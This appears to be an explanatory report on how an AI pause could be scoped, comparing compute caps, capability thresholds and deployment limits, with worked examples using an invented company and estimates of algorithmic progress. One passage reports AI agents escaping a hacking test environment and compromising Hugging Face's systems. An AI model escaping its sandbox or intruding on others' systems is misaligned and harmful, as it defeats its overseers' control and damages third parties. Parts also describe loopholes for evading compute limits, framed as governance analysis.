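# Compute, capability, model generation or deployment: what an AI pause should limit

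## What a pause stops and what it leaves running

A pause on AI development is a rule or promise to stop some part of that development, either for a set time or until someone meets a condition, such as setting up a regulator. A government could impose a pause, several companies could agree on one, or a single company could declare one for its own work. Two people who both support a pause may still disagree completely about its scope, meaning the activities, models and companies it covers. One may want nobody to train a larger model, while the other wants a company to withdraw a model that is already on sale.

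Pacing is milder than a pause because it slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it. In practice, the two terms overlap. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating the time at which AIs above a given capability level appear, yet the first option it lists is a temporary pause. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asks for pacing and rejects a halt. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar ask for a ban. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that their bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause other advanced development until a new federal department has written safety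 rules. A pause differs from a ban in that it is expected to end, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals to limit AI development foresee an end.

### The life of a model

A large AI model is a file of many billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that runs them. In the first and largest training run, a company's computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model predicts text or other data well. The run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second. Regulators can write a rule in either unit, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains, but a slow machine will reach any total if it runs for long enough.

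According to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take 4,000 chips twelve weeks, or 48,000 chips one week. During the run, only the company, and perhaps the cloud provider that rents it the chips, holds the model. The company can stop the run, and a government can forbid runs above a certain size or control who gets the chips.

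Post-training shapes a model further after this first run. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. A company can stop this stage by itself, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, with its largest planned run on hold for longer, while staff tightened the monitoring and isolation of research systems. The pause applied to training and research and did not withdraw anything customers were using.

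The next stages are testing and internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model, whether or not the public can use it. The weights are still on the company's machines, but the model is now running and may have tools, credentials and a network connection. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that during a test of hacking ability in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environment and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company can stop internal use separately. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited use by staff revealed failures that the pre-release tests had missed.

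Internal use also contributes to development, because AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable, is one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is the July escape.

Developers release models in one of two ways, and the difference matters greatly for a pause. Many companies sell access through an API, which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can then filter requests, watch for abuse, or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them, and there is no central way to switch the model off.

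In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would stay available. Release is a matter of degree. Perez notes that the two were one model released in two forms, Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 to the public behind filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model.

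A model keeps changing after release. Its developer may post-train it again or connect it to new tools. Customers may get better answers from the same weights through inference scaling, which means using more computation each time they run the model. Other companies may train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Updates can also make a model safer. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July after Anthropic trained a new filter against the bypass that had worried the government, and a rule that froze every released model exactly as it stood would have blocked that repair.

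### Three choices that proposals run together

Anyone drafting a pause has to choose which activity to limit, what measure triggers the limit, and how to treat existing models. These choices are largely independent, and a phrase like "pause frontier AI" doesn't specify any of them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

A pause can also limit activities other than training. A draft bill of March 2026 from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would impose a moratorium on building AI data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats limits on research as a second main measure alongside controls on chips. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that outsiders can monitor access to computing far more easily than they can monitor work on better algorithms, and that better algorithms increase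 what can be done with any computing that escapes control.

Stopping one activity also frees chips for others. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a single AI company that divides its computing among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause would require companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers, so existing models would run on more hardware than before. Gan studies a plan that first puts every chip on safety research, then resumes development along its old path. In Gan's scenario, one version of that plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. However, customers lose all the value they would have had from the company's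 services in the first two years. The percentages deserve little weight because the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Both plans halt work on more capable models, but the AI Futures Project's pause expands customers' use of existing models, while Gan's plan suspends it at first.

The trigger is the measure that brings a limit into force. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies, and a compute cap is a threshold above which training is banned. Existing law has used thresholds to impose duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a former US executive order required reports above 10^26 FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that such rules govern what developers do but settle little about who may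 obtain the capability afterwards.

A capability threshold works the same way, but uses measured ability instead of compute. A limit can also be based on dates. Under one of the AI Futures Project's options, companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Or a limit can be based on model generations, which are a developer's successive major models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 2023 open letter set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Another of the AI Futures Project's options would cap estimated risk, for example at one percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

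One measure can govern several activities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, bars deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A reader who knows only that OpenAI has capability thresholds can't tell whether crossing one delays a release or changes how the company develops the model.

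The proposals differ widely in how they treat existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a regime based on limits on training compute, which would let people keep running today's systems. The draft treaty bans new training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, with the second limit aimed at models that exist when the treaty takes effect. Its drafters concede that stopping people from using weights that are already public is not feasible, so they try only to prevent large modifications. Sanders and Casar would go furthest, with a bill that provides for monitoring at every stage of a model's life, the removal of dangerous capabilities and the supervised destruction of any superintelligence, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

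### The objection from models already in use

A halt to new training would not restrict the models people already use. Even if everyone obeyed it, every model now on sale could stay on sale. A criminal could keep using one to write malware, and a company could keep running an agent that has access to its payment system.

Gan makes this point precise with a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from running an existing model, and it builds up for as long as the model stays in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model with unknown properties, and it builds up with each gain in capability, regardless of how quickly the gain comes. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to build up.

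If the state hazard were a constant 0.01 a month, a figure used only for illustration, it would add up to 0.12 over twelve months. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, even without a new training run. Spreading the same capability gains over more months leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard, unless safety research reduces the danger in the meantime. A pause that moves idle chips to customers may also increase use of the models that create the state hazard. Perez, a law professor, objects that the pacing proposals of 2026 don't settle who may stop a system already in operation, or on what evidence.

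Defenders of a training limit can accept nearly all of this. *The Closing Window* permits the use of existing systems on the ground that they are not catastrophically dangerous, and in Gan's model danger rises with capability, so a halt at least keeps the monthly hazard from climbing. If the worst outcomes need a model stronger than any in use, stopping the next one is the right priority. But this argument depends on when the halt comes. In August 2026, the month the paper appeared, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The paper does provide for monitoring the use of catastrophically dangerous systems once they exist, down to small clusters of chips. The training limit would then also be a limit on use, with many more machines to monitor.

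### One company under five rules

The rules would affect an invented company, Larch, in very different ways. Larch trained its main model, Larch 2, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it through an API. It has also published the weights of a smaller model, Larch Mini, trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and thousands of people have downloaded them. The successor to Larch 2, Larch 3, is unreleased and halfway through a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Larch's researchers already use an early copy of it to write code.

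The five rules in the table are invented as well, each in a plain version:

| Rule | Larch 2 (API) | Larch Mini (open weights) | Larch 3 (unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap: no further training of any model past 10^25 FLOP | Stays on sale | Keeps circulating | Training stops; staff keep the early copy |
| Capability threshold: no training or use of a model that tests above Larch 2 | Stays on sale | Keeps circulating | Training and staff use stop once a test shows the crossing |
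| Freeze on new generations: no training or release of a successor | Stays on sale, with minor updates | Keeps circulating | Training and release stop; staff keep the early copy |
| Deployment limit: no public offer of any model, old or new, without a licence | Sales stop until licensed | Larch stops distributing it; downloaded copies keep running | Release stops; training and staff use continue |
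| Limit on internal research: no AI less than nine months old in AI research | Stays on sale | Keeps circulating | Research use stops; training continues with older tools |

Only the deployment limit affects Larch 2, because its drafter wrote "old or new". If the licence had applied only to new releases, the API would have stayed open. None of the five rules affects a copy of Larch Mini on somebody else's computer.

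Small changes in the numbers matter as much. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not affect Larch 3. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, Larch could not train even another Larch Mini, though the existing one would stay in circulation. If the capability threshold were set below Larch 2 instead of just above it, Larch would have to withdraw its main product. The compute cap also has a loophole that is easy to overlook. It stops the training of Larch 3 at 10^26 FLOP but does not restrict release, so Larch could start selling the half-trained copy the next day unless the drafter has added a rule against it.

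## Caps on training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, because it depends largely on the model's size and the amount of training data, both of which the developer chooses in advance. Larch, for example, could have calculated before training Larch 3 that it would exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can therefore refuse a training run before it starts.

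### From estimate to approval

The usual rule of thumb is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model learns to predict. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by some number and adds up the results, which makes about two operations per parameter. It then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more.

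Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over a cap of 10^24 FLOP but under a cap of 10^25. To meet the lower cap without shrinking the model, the developer would have to cut the data to about 2.4 trillion tokens.

Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula should count only that fraction. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. Using the total would make the estimate 23 times too high. The formula also leaves out the computing used for practice attempts during reinforcement learning. An inspector can check the developer's estimate against the hardware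 by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they actually reach and the length of the run.

The most detailed procedure is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Before a larger run, the developer would have to show an international technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. The inspectors would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. During the run, the body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order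 a halt if its abilities looked worrying. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, but the body could make exceptions for uses such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine.

A developer who meant to cheat would not report the run, so the treaty also controls the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips are doing. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside these facilities, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

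Inspectors at a declared facility still have to tell training apart from running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so limiting a facility to slow cables would let it run models but not train large ones. That difference may not last, because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites work at Google DeepMind in which researchers trained large models with about a hundredth of the connection speed previously needed.

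Their paper also proposes building the limit into the chips. A secure processor beside each chip would record how many operations had gone into every intermediate result and pass the record on as a receipt, and the receipts would add up to the total for the finished model. This hardware needs several years of research. A software update could provide a cruder version within a year, in which each chip is licensed for a set number of operations and stops when it has used them up, until a regulator issues a new licence. But a well-funded developer might tamper with the software, and a limit on individual chips still allows one large run to be split into many small ones.

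### The proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four set numerical thresholds. Two of these are MIRI's draft and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to hold off the risk of extinction from AI for at least 20 years, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), in which the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for preventing superintelligence while developing more limited AI tools. The figures for *A Narrow Path* below are taken from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column shows how many models were above each ban's threshold in 2025.

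| Proposal | Training banned above | Monitoring, reporting or licence from | Limit on speed or cluster size | Models above the ban in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) only in monitored facilities | 50 to 100 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, in Koopmanschap and Barten's listing | No figure | No figure | About 30 |
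| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 | None known |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting from 10^18 | None known |

The second row is less firm than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a first ceiling used in other proposals, and crossing it brings "higher scrutiny", not a ban. They leave the choice of number to a governing body, with an expert panel to revise it. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later listing may show what the group had in mind, but the group did not commit to it in the 2025 paper.

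The speed limits slow down any attempt to exceed the caps on total compute. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 116 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, while one running at 10^19 FLOP/s takes about 3.2 years. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to the cluster that trains a model, inspectors would have more than three years to notice a developer secretly trying to break the cap. The speed limit would also tighten the cap for honest developers, since a one-year run could reach only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

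Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s restricts how fast a finished system may compute its answers and would not slow a training run. It is meant to prevent anyone from running an AI that thinks far faster than people can follow. By his conversion of chips into FLOP/s, the limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s working on one system's output. His plan controls training speed more loosely, by requiring any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 1,000 H100s, to get regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

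The highest proposed caps are 1,000 times the lowest, and the largest existing models fall between them. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times MIRI's cap and half of each of the two highest caps. When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, no trained system had reached it.

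A cap of 10^27 FLOP may no longer be above the models on sale. MIRI's draft cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If that pace held, the largest runs of 2026 used between 2 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, above every cap in the table. This is an extrapolation, and developers seldom publish the totals that would confirm it.

### Why measure compute at all

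A cap on training compute is an indirect limit on what a model can do, since nobody regards a large training run as harmful in itself. The drafters at MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, and a test afterwards may come too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a developer is also less likely to cross a compute limit by accident, because it knows the total in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities cannot find a danger that nobody has thought to test for. A rule can combine compute and capability measures by using compute to select the models that need testing.

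Training compute is only a rough measure of a model's ability, since better algorithms, better data and inference scaling can all make a model more capable for the same amount of training. MIRI accepts this, and its draft restricts research on training methods for that reason.

The forum post *Beyond the threshold* argues that compute is easier to measure than ability, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP either took place or did not, whereas tests of ability depend on disputed benchmarks. But the compute count also depends on conventions. MIRI's draft converts operations to a 16-bit standard, while an earlier treaty text by Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), counts 32-bit operations.

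Distillation can greatly change how much compute a model counts as using. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP training a small model on the outputs of a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under a rule that counts only the new run, the small model counts as 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's accounting includes the teacher model, data preparation and any later fine-tuning, which brings the total to slightly more than 5 × 10^26. It leaves out discarded trial models. Regulators can settle such questions, but they must do so before anyone can say whether a run was legal.

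Outsiders can check compliance with a cap because few companies make the necessary hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could track new chips from these factories to data centres. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

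Larger data centres are easier to detect in satellite images because they are identified mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container. One method of classifying satellite images found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A government that deliberately hid a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

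At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days but would need almost 32 years to perform 10^27. A high cap is therefore fairly easy to enforce, but it permits nearly all training. Lowering the cap would rule out far more, but inspectors would then have to find sites that satellites cannot identify. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as its 16-chip limit.

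Whether a cap burdens only a few large firms also depends on how high it is set. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could pay. At the same price per operation, a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about a billion dollars.

MIRI set its cap as low as 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much compute a dangerously capable model would need. It also expects a treaty to take one or two years to enter into force, and better algorithms will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable in the meantime. However, training runs 500 times larger have not caused a catastrophe, and the cap would stop a university from training a model weaker than many that anyone can already download. MIRI agrees that the frontier models of the time were not dangerous in the way that concerns it, but defends the gap between those models and its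 cap as a safety margin. Whether the margin is excessive depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve and whether a treaty could slow that improvement.

### Thresholds in existing law

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law article, starts from the problem that a law against the gravest risks must first identify which models deserve attention. Legal thresholds address this problem. Those in force impose duties, and a developer that fulfills those duties may train a model of any size.

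Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model and protect it against theft, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them with fines. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the Commission can change this threshold without taking a new law through Parliament. The Commission has separate powers to restrict or withdraw a model, but crossing the threshold does not by itself trigger them. Aguirre objects that the Act regulates what companies offer in Europe and leaves them free to develop superintelligence elsewhere.

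California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 with effect from January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. The largest must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. The federal reporting rule with the same threshold ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

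Larch's planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed both thresholds. The company would have to write reports, run tests and answer to regulators, but it could still put Larch 3 on sale as planned. The European and Californian laws are a precedent for using training compute as the unit of measurement in a pause, but neither has tested whether a government can make companies stop.

### Models trained before the cap

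MIRI's draft treaty would let people go on using every existing model, including those whose weights are not public. Data centres could keep running current versions of services such as ChatGPT, subject to inspection. The treaty would ban deploying superintelligence, but no existing model would fall under that ban merely because of its training compute.

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* uses much broader wording. It would oblige states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above its Moratorium Threshold. Read on its own, that obligation would force a company to shut down an existing model above the threshold and delete its weights. Two treaties with the same threshold and the same method of counting compute could therefore differ on whether the largest services already running would have to close.

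Aguirre first asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, which would not affect existing models. The licensing system he proposes for later would prohibit the deployment of any model above that cap, including existing ones, until an international agreement raises it. This ban would not have removed any model from the market in March 2025, but if a model now on sale took 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train, its developer would have to withdraw it. Models under the cap could also need a licence, because companies would need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low, before deploying a highly capable general model.

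The rules on updates differ just as much. By the formula above, MIRI's post-training limit still lets a developer train an old 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens, or 1.6 percent of the 15 trillion in the earlier example. That is enough to correct many faults. Because the limit applies to each run, a developer might try to exceed it in total through a series of smaller runs. Inspectors must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, and they would have to refuse the extra ones.

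Aguirre's accounting closes that loophole by counting all fine-tuning toward the model's lifetime compute total. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, *A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it uses. That would cover low-compute improvements that MIRI's limit permits.

MIRI's article on training limits only training runs, not the sale or publication of models. The owner of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could keep selling access to it, or publish its weights for the first time, while a competitor who tried to train a model with one hundredth as much compute would break the treaty. Aguirre would hold open-weight models to the same safety criteria as any others. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could release the model without a key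 from an oversight body. These chips could not lock existing models or prevent a developer from using a new one internally.

Chips with a fixed budget of operations could stop more than the cap requires, because they use up the budget whether they are training a new model or running an old one. A regulator who refused to renew the licences in a data centre would shut down the services there along with any training. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the budgets to stop large training runs, so whether existing services could continue would depend on how the regulator issued licences.

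The objection that a pause leaves released models running therefore applies almost in full to MIRI's draft, and much less to a treaty that bans possession and use. MIRI's draft would stop training above its limit but leave existing models in place. This is striking because the precedents it cites for a limit below the current maximum reduced existing stocks of weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union retire thousands of warheads.

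*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for limiting training because inspectors can verify whether someone is training a new model far more easily than they can verify that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work. It accepts that a treaty would also have to control use once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI research. Its assessment in August 2025 was that existing models did not obviously have the ability to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially. MIRI restated the limits in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment.

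## How capability can grow under a compute cap

Models can improve every year under a fixed cap on training compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data.

Suppose that a given level of ability takes C FLOP of training today, and that the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years it is

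C / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. Larch, an invented company, planned to train Larch 3 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times a cap of 10^25. Larch could comply with the cap and still train an equally capable model after 2.7 years at g = 3, or after 1.3 years at g = 10.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model released about seven and a half months later. The newer model performed better, although its training took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth as much. That puts it under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, while the older model is over the cap. The newer model also writes much longer answers, and the extra compute this takes offsets part of the saving in training.

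### How fast the requirement falls

The standard value of g was 3 for some time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated it in 2024 using language models from 2012 to 2023, counting only the first, largest training run. Later estimates range from about 2.5 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

Scher used the most direct method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through these records. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the lines he trusted more falls almost 60-fold a year, but it includes one line that falls an implausible 30,000-fold. After looking at other evidence, he concluded that the rate was about 20-fold a year.

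A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. Scher removed both and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The result is still open to doubt because developers increasingly train with the benchmarks in mind, which raises scores more than useful ability. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so use inference compute in place of some training compute.

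Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and found a median of about 10, but they considered the method quite unreliable. GPT-5 shows why, since it came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would give a 240-million-fold improvement.

Other methods give lower figures. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5 using time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They warn that they inferred the effect of compute from only two families of models. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After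 removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms.

Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and gave 10 as his best guess for all training, including post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates into the newest figure, a lower rate of about 2.5. However, it focuses mainly on the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, and its inputs are from 2025 or earlier, so the lower figure is not evidence that progress in training slowed during 2026.

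The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before a training run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP could match the largest runs of 2025, which used about 500 times as much compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | g per year | Range given | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | First training run, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 5.7 |
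| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Mostly first training run | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | 5.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct method | Mostly first training run | 10 | 2 to 400 | 2.7 |
| Scher, overall view | Catching up with existing models | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.7 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 6.8 |

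These figures don't show whether MIRI's cap would keep its margin for two years or seven, but even under the slowest estimate the margin would disappear within the decade.

Scher distinguishes catching up, which means reaching an existing model's ability with less compute, from advancing the frontier. Catching up is probably faster, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's outputs. MIRI's draft would leave the largest existing models in use, so developers under the cap could still learn from far stronger models. The catch-up rate is therefore the better guide to progress under the cap until new models match the best old ones. After that, developers would have no stronger model to copy, and progress would probably slow.

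### Whether the cap would slow progress too

All these rates were measured over years when training runs were also growing quickly. If some of the progress depended on that growth, progress would be slower under a cap.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares small models trained with old and new methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Because this advantage grows with scale, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using the transformer in larger training runs. By the paper's extrapolation, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

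Their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Ho finds the idea plausible but incomplete. He points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains the improvement more easily. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, and a compute cap doesn't limit that spending.

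*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates improvements that work at any scale from those that need a large training run. In tests on two sizes of a small language model, the improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Those that depend on scale made the smaller model worse but did better on the larger one. The researchers conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but not stop it entirely.

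How a compute cap affects a method depends on how much training compute the method needs to be useful. In the mixture-of-experts design, for example, a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The design reportedly helps most in models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The strictest proposed cap is 10^24 FLOP, so a developer under that cap could still use it. The developer would lose methods that help only above the cap, along with the chance to discover them. Ho cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and reported that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones.

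### More computing for each answer

Critics questioned training compute as a measure of danger before reasoning models appeared. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail. Two months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute.

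Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found a gap in the European Union's AI Act. The Act counts the compute used to train a model, and only a very generous reading of that wording would cover the source of a reasoning model's extra ability. Caputo also thought that the growth of training runs might be ending. The largest runs kept growing in 2025, so that part of the argument now looks weak, but the gap in the wording does not depend on it.

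The philosopher Toby Ord stated the problem most fully in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He uses a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by 10 improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by about 5 (10^0.7). A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It would be legal under every cap in the previous section, yet perform about as well as a model trained at the highest of them.

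Someone with one important problem could afford to use 10,000 times the usual computing on it, though nobody could afford that for every customer. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters normally answers in 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, an answer of 10 million tokens would take 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 chip at full speed could do that in 23 minutes. Chips usually run well below full speed when they generate text, but even at a fiftieth of full speed the answer would take less than a day.

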